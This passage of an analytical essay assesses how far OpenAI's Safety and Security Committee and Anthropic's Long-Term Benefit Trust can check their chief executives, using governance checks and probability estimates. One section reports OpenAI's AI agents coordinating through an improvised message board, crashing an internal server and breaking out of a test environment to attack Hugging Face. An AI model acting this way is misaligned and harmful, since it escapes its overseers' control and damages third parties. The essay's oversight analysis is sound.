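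- **Smaller powers than dismissal.** Hardly anyone would resign over a two-week delay to one model. A body that can delay or veto a release can act early, while the dispute is still about the model and not about who runs the company.
- **Outside allies.** A regulator with the power to enforce the body's decision doesn't hold shares in the company or work for the chief executive. The members should know whom to call there before a dispute begins.
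- **Several sources of money and computing power.** If one investor supplies most of both, the members should find out in advance what it would do if they dismissed the chief executive.
- **A record of having refused something.** The most convincing refusal is one that cost the company money, that the chief executive opposed, and that was still in force months later.

### Why a record without refusals is ambiguous

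Many bodies have never publicly refused anything. The members may approve whatever the chief executive wants. Or the company may know the members are strict, and fix or abandon bad proposals before submitting them. The members may also settle disputes in private, or may have considered only safe models so far. All of these produce the same public record.

A simple calculation shows how much the explanation matters. Suppose that strict reviewers would refuse one release in ten and compliant reviewers would refuse none, and that an outsider at first thinks both equally likely. After 20 releases without a refusal, the probability that the reviewers are strict is

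0.9²⁰ ÷ (0.9²⁰ + 1) ≈ 11%.

After five releases without a refusal, the probability that the reviewers are strict is still 37%, so a new body's clean record is weak evidence about how strict it is. If the company expects strict reviewers to refuse bad proposals and withdraws most of them beforehand, strict reviewers might refuse only one release in a hundred. In that case, the probability after 20 releases without a refusal is about 45%, close to the initial 50%.

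An outsider can learn more from what changed during the reviews. The members could publish how often they asked for another test, imposed a condition or postponed a date, and how many proposals the company withdrew after they asked questions. Strict reviewers will usually have many such changes to report, even if they never formally refused a proposal. Companies rarely have to publish any of this. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, says this makes it "really hard to know how well a company is governed". If a company won't publish these figures, an outsider can ask a former member to name a release that the body delayed or changed.

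## Combining the results, with OpenAI's safety committee as the example

Averaging the results of the six checks can hide a serious failure. Suppose each check is worth up to 2 points, and a review body scores 2 on five of them but 0 on appointment and removal, because the chief executive can dismiss its members at will. The body still gets 10 points out of 12, or 83%, even though the chief executive could replace all its members tomorrow with people who will approve the release.

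As with the central bank index, a good average can hide one rule that makes the others useless. A company could also raise its average by making a fairly easy change, such as paying the reviewers through a trust, while the chief executive keeps the power to dismiss them.

### Reporting the weakest result first

It is better to report the weakest result first and then the rest, each with its evidence and what is still unknown. The weakest result is the one that would most easily let the chief executive get a disputed release past the body.

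The outsider has to imagine a chief executive who badly wants the release, and work out the easiest way to get it under all the rules together. This takes judgement, because the rules affect one another. For example, a rule that lets members be dismissed at will usually destroys the body's independence, but it does much less damage if an outside institution picks every successor and the release has to wait until the new members approve it.

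When the outsider can't find an answer, they should write "unknown" instead of giving a middling score, and say what each possible answer would mean. For example, if nobody outside the company knows who can remove the members, a score of 1 out of 2 suggests that the rules are half good, when they may be excellent or useless.

Every report opens with bad news, because every body has a weakest result, and companies may object that this is harsh. The severity still varies between reports. "The chief executive can dismiss any member at will" is a much worse opening than "Members get their papers only five days before they vote".

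### A chain of probabilities

A rough calculation shows why one weak result matters so much. Take a dangerous release that the chief executive wants. To stop it, the members have to learn of the danger and object, their powers have to cover the decision, and the decision has to hold. The figures here are invented:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have all happened |
|---|---|
| The body learns of the danger | 80% |
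| It objects | 70% |
| It has the power to stop the release | 90% |
| Its decision holds | 50% |

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 25%

The body stops about one such release in four, although none of the four figures is below 50%.

Each figure is conditional on the one before. The 70% applies only to dangers the members know about, and the 50% only to cases in which they objected and had the power to act. The last figure should be the share of the body's decisions that hold when the chief executive is determined to reverse them. If that is only 10%, the total falls to about 5%. Using the body's ordinary decisions would make the figure too high, because perhaps 95% of those hold simply because the chief executive doesn't mind them.

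The total can't be higher than the smallest figure. Even if the first three steps were certain, this body would stop only half of the dangerous releases. A given increase also raises the total most when it is made to the smallest figure. Adding ten percentage points to the last step raises the total to about 30%, while adding ten to the third raises it to only 28%.

An unknown can go into the calculation as a range. If the chance that the body learns of the danger could be anything from 30% to 90%, the total lies between about 9% and 28%. Nobody has real data for these steps, so an outsider shouldn't publish the total as an estimate. The calculation is more useful for deciding which question to ask the company first.

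### OpenAI's committee and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a good example because two American states have put its powers in writing. It took its present form in September 2024, when it replaced a committee that included Altman and five of his staff. OpenAI said then that company leaders would brief the members on safety tests for major releases. The members would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams, receive reports on models already in use, and approve the criteria a model had to meet before launch.

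In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, to make raising money easier. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI wanted them to agree not to oppose the change. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped that plan after pressure from both offices. Each attorney general then agreed not to object, in return for commitments from OpenAI.

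### What the California agreement says

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a six-page agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit, signed on 27 October 2025. Its main terms on the committee are:

- The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit, not of the commercial company, and keeps the authority that the nonprofit's board gave it in September 2024.
- The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general gets a copy.
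- The SSC can demand safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The chair cannot be a director of the company, but can observe all meetings of its board and committees and receives the information its directors receive.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.

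Delaware obtained almost the same commitments. OpenAI can't end the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes about it. These terms protect the committee's mandate far better than a board resolution would.

The agreement still leaves the Foundation's board a lot of discretion over the SSC. OpenAI has to give the attorney general advance notice of a material change to the SSC's authority but doesn't need consent. If the board took away the power to halt releases, California could cite the agreement's wording that the committee "will continue to have" that power. A narrower definition of what counts as a safety issue would be harder to challenge. Apart from the rules about the chair, the agreement doesn't cover who sits on the committee, how many members it has or how they lose their seats.

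The contract that grants the approval right is not public either. Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog report on OpenAI's compliance, points out that outsiders therefore don't know which decisions need the committee's approval. Its writers, from the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. They want OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive a stock market listing, which the company reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

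According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company's culture puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It is unclear whether the suit relies on the 2025 agreement.

### How a case reaches the committee

The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out the path that a new model follows. As OpenAI describes it there:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).
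2. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as helping a novice to make a known biological weapon. If it hasn't, the SAG can recommend no further action.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report, and the SAG judges whether they reduce the risk enough.
4. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model, and may accept the remaining risk.
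5. The SSC can review the decision and demand reports and information. The board can reverse the decision.

The marking procedure marks Altman, any delegate and the SAG, since Altman or a delegate appoints the SAG's members and chair. Marked people therefore control the first four steps, except for the tests, which Altman's employees run. The SAG's chair has much of that control, because the chair makes any final decision the group needs. A case can end at step 2 if the SAG concludes that the model isn't dangerous enough to need safeguards. However, the framework lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation.

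The path continues past the chief executive to a committee that he doesn't formally control, so it is not a loop. But the framework's wording, that the SSC "can review decisions", doesn't guarantee that it reviews each one. Under this wording, a release goes ahead unless the committee or the board steps in. The approval right in the California agreement suggests instead that a release has to wait for the committee.

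It is hard to tell what happens in practice. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in May 2026 that the committee's requests for more data before its "final review" had delayed some models, so at least those releases waited for it. But OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. An outsider should ask whether OpenAI has ever released a major model before the committee finished its review.

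### The framework after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, but the new version doesn't seem to have appeared by 18 November, four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the attack, and early evidence that the Astra model might reach the Critical level in cyber capability.

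The 2025 framework doesn't specify what safeguards a Critical model needs. It requires OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it has specified them, and states that OpenAI expects to update the document before any model reaches that level. OpenAI nevertheless declared Astra Critical under the existing version on 1 September, four days after its largest training run had resumed.

Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for improvising safeguards that should already have been in the framework. OpenAI could fairly answer that it had specified safeguards for critical capabilities in its September announcement rather than in the framework. A committee could still more easily hold management to a standard that was set before the model existed.

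Later in September OpenAI began to describe "safety cases", structured arguments with evidence that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was still working on a framework to make these practices official. By November OpenAI wrote that it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public. These changes may well be better than the old path, but the public can't yet compare the two clause by clause.

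The old framework is also out of date about OpenAI. It mentions one board, though the company now has two, and omits the committee's power to halt a release. Someone who read only the framework would underestimate the committee.

Altman might approve the new version himself. In 2024 OpenAI said the SSC would approve its framework for launches. But under the 2025 framework, the SAG makes a recommendation on proposed changes, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. If OpenAI handles the new version this way, Altman could decide which cases reach the committee that reviews him. OpenAI might not tell California in advance, because it could argue that changing the SAG's procedure doesn't change the SSC's authority.

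OpenAI also wrote a separate legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to meet California's frontier AI law and the European code of practice. Under the California law, a developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to Not For Private Gain, the *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves out several of the SAG's duties and applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases to the public. The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) says "remains the foundation" of its approach, makes more detailed promises but is harder to enforce.

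### Who chooses the directors

The SSC's members are directors of the Foundation, so the committee can't be more independent than the Foundation's board. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors chose new directors themselves and could remove one another by majority vote. The bylaws may have changed since, but neither state's agreement gives an outsider a say in who joins the board.

Not For Private Gain lists ten directors of the Foundation as of early September 2026: Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, Bret Taylor, David Vélez and Robin Vince. All except Kolter also sit on the commercial company's board. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board that month, so nine of its eleven directors now sit on both boards. Besides Altman, only D'Angelo was a director before the crisis of November 2023.

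Altman sits on each board but not on the SSC. He has one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board and would need five more for a majority. He is also the only director who works for OpenAI, so none of the other directors works for him.

Several directors do have a business interest in the company, though:

- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer.
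- Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, two banks that buy OpenAI's products.
- Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the energy company Helion.

If an outsider counts everyone with such a tie as a supporter of Altman, Altman has six of eleven votes, and the procedure marks the board and then the SSC. That seems too strict. Two banks can buy AI models elsewhere, and OpenAI probably needs them at least as much as they need OpenAI. D'Angelo's support is also doubtful, because he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Without Vélez, Vince and D'Angelo, Altman has three votes and needs three more. The result depends on how strong these ties are, so an outsider should investigate them before anything else about the board.

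The commercial company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board itself decides who is independent, much as boards do under stock exchange rules. OpenAI hasn't made clear which directors it counts as independent.

### The committee's own members

Christiano joined the four members named in September 2024, which makes five if nobody has left. Three of the five (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) are also directors of the commercial company, so most of the people who review its releases also help run it.

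To deal with this, the California agreement requires safety decisions to be based on the mission alone. The rule also applies to the SSC's members. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each. Oddly, the commercial company's own chief compliance officer provides that training, together with outside lawyers.

The Foundation's wealth creates a conflict of interest that training cannot remove. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $190 billion after a funding round in March 2026. If a delayed release cut the company's value by 2%, the Foundation would lose $3.8 billion on paper, nearly four times the minimum of $1 billion it planned to spend over the following year. A member who wants to fund medical research might sincerely believe that avoiding that loss serves the mission. Ellen Aprill, the law professor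 who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The members' pay is unknown, as is whether they own shares in OpenAI. American charities must report their directors' pay in public annual tax returns, so part of this information should eventually appear there. According to Route Fifty, OpenAI didn't reply when the news organisation CalMatters asked in 2025 how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

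### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano is the member most likely to disagree with OpenAI about risk. From 2017 to 2021, he led its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked for the American government on testing advanced models. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He remains a government adviser, but in that job he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

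Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stressed that these numbers express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model. He doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He also wrote that his joining the board neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

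The appointment adds expertise to the committee and probably makes it more likely that a member will object, but it doesn't change who controls the seats. Altman and the directors who share the commercial board with him still have nine of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board, and Christiano has one of the committee's five votes. He worked under OpenAI's management for four years, although he left in 2021 and has since made public statements that few loyal former employees would make.

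Christiano also helps OpenAI keep a promise to Delaware and California that, within a year of the restructuring, a director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. He can attend the commercial board's meetings as an observer but can't vote, which satisfies Delaware's version. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means a director at the time of signing, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the other directors should have left the commercial board by late October 2026. But "current" may only mean a director when the year ends. California's attorney general could settle the point by saying which reading he accepts.

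### What the committee gets to know

On paper, the SSC has good access to information. Kolter can sit in on the company's board meetings, and the committee can demand reports from management. The Foundation is also entitled to staff and technology from the company without charge. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

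Using those rights takes time and expertise, and the committee consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and had no chief executive of its own by September. Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the Foundation had staff for safety research. He answered that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may not have been describing oversight. If the committee has no analysts, the Foundation's board could insist on them, and management could not refuse.

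The committee would have needed to hear about several events in the months before the Hugging Face attack. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack soon followed.

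It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about any of this before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation, which is sensible but came too late to prevent the attack. A safety committee exists to deal with problems like agents breaking out of their test environment. Directors can't follow every odd result in a research lab, and no one knew at the time where these events would lead, but an analyst with access to the incident records could have raised the matter in June.

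### How the committee has used its powers

In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release. He described the committee's scope, which according to Fortune (2025) ranges from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

Six months later, he testified at the Musk trial that the SSC had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for information. He added that the committee had met no pushback. This sworn testimony is real evidence that the committee does something.

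The committee's requests for delays are weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute. Kolter didn't name the models or say how long the delays were. If nobody pushed back, the requests may have mattered little to the company, or management may have agreed with them. A compliant committee could also ask for a short delay now and then. Suppose a strict committee had an 80% chance of producing such a record and a compliant one had a 40% chance. An outsider who first thought both kinds equally likely should, after seeing the record, put the chance that the committee is strict at 67%, a modest rise from 50%.

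The committee's part in the two most recent Astra decisions is unclear. An outsider would want to know whether the committee approved the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, when it received the evidence, and whether it set conditions. Christiano's statement on joining was published six days after the rollout began, so the committee probably handled the case without him.

OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and in November the company described the decision as its own. The SSC might have ordered the delay, management might have decided alone, or management might have held the model back because it expected the committee to object. The third possibility would mean the committee has influence, but outsiders can't distinguish it from the second. OpenAI could settle the matter by saying who made the final decision.

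### The Mission Advisory Council

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their letter to another body, the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and colleagues list it with the SSC and the SAG as having "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The council seems to have no public charter or list of members, and it is unclear who appoints it or what it can do. The California agreement mentions a Mission & Strategy Committee of the nonprofit's board, which meets the attorney general's office twice a year, but nothing shows that the two bodies are connected.

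In such a case, an outsider can run the marking procedure twice, first assuming that Altman controls the council and then assuming that he doesn't. If he does, the path stays as it was, with the SSC as the only unmarked reviewer. If he doesn't, the council could give staff a second way out of the loop, but only if it has binding power or can take a case to the SSC. Until OpenAI publishes the council's mandate, the outsider shouldn't let the council improve the result of any check.

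### The committee's six results

Judged on what is public, and with the weakest result first, the committee comes out as follows:

| Check | Result | Main evidence | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is told | Weak | Management briefs part-time members, who seem to have no staff of their own | Whether it knew of the agents' behaviour before the Hugging Face attack |
| Appointment and removal | Mixed | The Foundation's board controls the seats, and Altman has one vote of eleven | The current bylaws, and who proposed each member |
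| Pay and ties | Mixed | Three of five members also sit on the commercial board, and one runs a major customer | Members' pay and shareholdings |
| Escalation path | Mixed | The path continues past Altman, but the framework doesn't send every case to the committee | Whether releases always wait for its review |
| Binding power | Mixed | It can halt releases and has requested two delays | The contract's wording, and what happens if Altman resists |
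| Mandate | Fairly strong | Two states hold written commitments, and OpenAI can't end California's alone | Whether the committee's rights survive a stock market listing |

If a weak result scored 0 points, a mixed one 1 and a strong one 2, the committee would score 6 out of 12. That total would not show that its mandate is well protected but it appears to lack staff.

Information comes first because withholding it is management's easiest way to get around the committee. Altman would need the votes of five other directors to replace the members. The board would have to notify California, and perhaps defend itself in court, if it took away the committee's power to halt releases. But management could leave the worst test results out of a briefing without a vote, and part-time members who have no analysts would probably not notice.

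A selective briefing could stay secret for years, while replacing the whole committee would be public and would alarm both attorneys general. That is a reason to rank selective briefing above appointment and removal. The reverse order is also reasonable, particularly for someone who thinks the directors' business ties are strong, because a board that shares nine of its eleven directors with the company could replace the whole committee.

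The weakest result is also the cheapest to improve. The Foundation could hire a few analysts who report to Kolter, give them permanent access to test results and incident records, and let safety staff contact them directly. Its board already has the right to demand that access, and the Foundation could easily afford a team that small.

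## Applying the tests to Anthropic and other developers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't, because its main power is to choose directors. Its ability to check Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore depends on how many directors it really controls. Anthropic changed that number in 2026, when it rewrote its voting rules to sell shares to the public.

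### Who elects the seven directors

The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Two other classes, F and T, have a single share each. Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders control, owns the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The trust owns the Class T share. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, five trustees vote it as a unit, can't sell it, and neither gain nor lose money from it.

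In some accounts, including Stokel-Walker's and the one in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust chooses four of the seven directors. According to La Nación's more exact account, the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect another three, so the founders, with 50.1%, decide who those three are. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

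The trust's control of most board seats helps the founders here, because it makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its usual requirements, including the one on independent nominating committees. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

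Suppose the trust's three directors want to stop a release and the three whom the founders elected want to go ahead. The seventh seat then settles the matter:

| Seventh seat | Votes to stop | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trust's directors | 4 | 3 | The board stops the release |
| Sides with the founders' directors | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| Empty | 3 | 3 | Tie |

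*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that before the offering, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. It is unclear whether that rule still applies. If it does, an empty seat gives Amodei the deciding vote, and the founders' side would gain by rejecting every candidate the trust proposed.

On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, one of those directors, stepped down on 22 May, and the trust still hadn't replaced him on 7 October.

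### What the offering changed

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect a gradually increasing number of Anthropic's directors. At the end of 2023, the trust elected one of five. By the autumn of 2026, it had the right to elect four of seven, and the offering then made its right to elect one of those four conditional.

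| | Just before the offering | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Elected four directors | Elects three and nominates a fourth |
| Common shareholders | Elected two (Dario and Daniela Amodei) | Elect three, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands |
| Investors with preferred shares | Elected one (Yasmin Razavi) | Have no seat of their own |
| Ties | The chief executive decided | Unclear |

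Razavi owed her seat to investors, so before the offering the Amodeis couldn't win a three-to-three tie without persuading a director the founders had not chosen. Now the founders can elect all three directors on their side. The offering shifted influence from investors to the founders, and the trust also lost a little.

However, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not control the founders' votes by himself. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so four of the other six could outvote him. If a majority can't agree, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The founders also have almost equal holdings of Class A shares, between 241 million and 245 million each, according to Financial Express.

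Applied strictly, the marking procedure would still count the other founders with Amodei, because they work at the company he runs and one of them is his sister. That seems too harsh on people who helped start the company and don't need their salaries. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* points out that the seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, so an outsider can't rely on them to split over one release. On the strict count, Amodei has three of the board's seven votes and needs one more for a majority.

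The founders' majority ends about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms. That could slow the trust, unless it can still remove its own directors before their terms end.

### The trustees

Trustees serve for one year and elect their successors, so neither Amodei nor the other founders vote on who joins. That is a better safeguard than any OpenAI's committee has. But a trustee who falls out with the others can lose the seat within a year. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called selecting five people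 for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

In mid-2026 the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston could find only three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. It is unclear whether the trust has since filled its other two seats. If the trust decides by majority, two trustees were enough to choose most of Anthropic's board at that time.

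Kingston thinks the trust covers foreign policy and economic disruption well, but worries that it no longer has experts on losing control of AI. It had one at the end of 2023, when Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's committee, was a trustee. Bernanke at least takes the danger seriously, since he endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. But trustees without technical training would have to rely on someone else, often an Anthropic employee, to tell them whether a test result is alarming.

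The trustees' share gives them no financial stake in the company, and the prospectus describes the arrangements as designed to "minimize" their exposure to its performance. It is less clear whether they receive a fee, who sets it, and who can remove a trustee for misconduct.

The answers should be in the trust agreement. Bilanz, which carried a *Wall Street Journal* article four days before the public filing, described the trust's terms as undisclosed. loops adds that the trust also seems to be a party to a separate voting agreement, unpublished at the time, that could require it to choose directors in certain ways. An outsider should ask for both documents before crediting the trust with any rule that depends on them.

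### Who could end the trust

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried approves of Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust. Fortune (2026) calls this power a "kill switch". The offering may have changed who can use it.

Suppose that ending the trust takes three quarters of all votes and that the founders' Class F votes count. Those votes give the founders 50.1%, so they need another 24.9 percentage points, about half of what everyone else holds. They also own Class A shares, so they would need even less from outsiders. The outside investors have at most 49.9%, so they could not end the trust without the founders even if they all agreed. The power to end the trust would then belong mostly to the founders, and Fried's argument that investors can restrain the trustees would no longer work.

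The real threshold may be different, and the Class F share may not count towards it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain matters through Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The trust therefore depends on people who work for the chief executive, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff sided with the chief executive.

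On the other hand, the founders would have to publicly persuade a large part of the workforce in a dispute about safety, at a company that recruits people who care about safety. Stokel-Walker also describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties have to agree. The company's charter seems to offer no easier way. Before the offering, it required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes to turn the Class T share into an ordinary one.

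### Tracing a disputed release

The trust has power over directors but not over individual models. According to Popular AI, the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and they influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. They also can't directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President".

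Bilanz reports that the trust can block important decisions. Before the offering, Anthropic also had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions. These included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, neither of which is an ordinary product release. loops presumes that this notice gives the trust time to act through its directors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on severe risks, sets out how a model gets approved. Under the version of May 2025, a disputed release would have taken this path:

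1. Staff test the model and report on its capabilities. If it has crossed a danger threshold, they also report on the safeguards.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether to go ahead.
3. If they do, they share the decision and the reports with the board and the trust before the release.
4. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously to the officer. A report about the officer's own conduct can go to a member of the board.

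Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so an outsider should check each step against the current text.

The procedure marks Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who works under the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the post in October 2024. He has more standing to disagree than most employees and an equal vote in Founder LLC, but he also shares the founders' interest in the company's growth.

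The board hears of the decision before the release and can reverse it, so this path is not a loop. But the board only has to be informed, so the release goes ahead if the directors do nothing. The policy set no minimum notice period. The reporting channel covers breaches of the policy, so, like OpenAI's, it may not help an engineer who thinks the decision is wrong but not a breach.

Stokel-Walker asked who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and found no clear answer in the prospectus. Frazier replied, "I don't think I've seen any explicit mandate" to defer to the board. The board could still order Amodei to wait, but Frazier knows of no rule that sends such a case to the directors. Without one, they would have to find out about the case and choose to act.

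The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its current members, according to The Standard, are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, according to loops, who inferred Liddell's election by elimination. Neither works for Amodei, which is a better start than OpenAI's committee of May 2024 had. But with two members, every vote has to be unanimous, and one absence or resignation could stop the committee from acting. It is unclear whether the committee can hold back a release or only give advice.

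Suppose Amodei tells the board and the trust on a Monday that a model will come out a week later. The trustees read the reports and want to stop the release. They could replace all three of their directors that week, if the rules let them act that fast, but they would still have only three votes. They would also need the vote of the seventh director, whom they can't replace without the nominating committee. If that director agrees with Amodei, the model comes out on schedule even though the trustees have used their strongest power.

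### Whether the trust has power in practice

Long before the offering, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, because shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it and the details were secret. The prospectus answered part of this criticism by making the voting rules public. It also gave critics a new argument, since the founders now hold a fixed majority of general votes and have a say over the seventh director.

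Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that if the trustees disagree with their directors, they have to go to the trouble of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". The Los Angeles Times considers the founders' control impregnable by design and says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders were no longer devoted to safety.

Anthropic replies that the trust is independent enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic wanted directors to have the right incentives when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. A body designed for such moments doesn't need to approve each model. The threat of removal may also be enough to influence directors, and it would leave no public trace.

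The company's other defence is stability. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim but that she could imagine a similar crisis.

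Israel's answer probably reassured investors, but it should slightly worry anyone who wants a check on the chief executive. Anthropic made a sudden dismissal less likely partly by keeping the trustees away from the decision. Giving the trustees the power to delay a single model would have been a better way to avoid a crisis, because it would have kept them involved.

Defenders can also point out that the prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If they are as committed to safety as they claim, their majority protects the mission from impatient investors. This is a reason to trust the founders, but it doesn't show that anyone can check them. The pledge may also be less reassuring than it seems, because someone who plans to give away a fortune may still want it to be as large as possible.

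The offering should at least produce more information. Gadinis expects a public company to face many more questions and to answer them, partly because securities law requires it and partly to win investors' trust. Investors will mostly ask about money, but they also have reason to care about a dispute between the trust and the founders.

### The trust's six results

With the weakest result first, as for OpenAI's committee, the trust comes out as follows:

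| Check | Result | Main evidence | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding power | Weak | It has no say over a release and directly elects only three of seven directors | How the seventh director would vote, and who breaks ties |
| Escalation path | Mixed | Under the May 2025 policy, the chief executive and an officer decided and then informed the board and the trust | Which disputes have to reach the board now |
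| What it is told | Mixed | It received the reports behind a release under that policy, and notice of some major actions | How much notice it gets, and whether trustees can question staff |
| Mandate | Mixed | A large enough majority of shareholders can end it | The majority required, and whether the founders' special share counts |
| Appointment and removal | Fairly strong | Trustees elect their own successors | Who can remove a trustee, and what the voting agreement requires |
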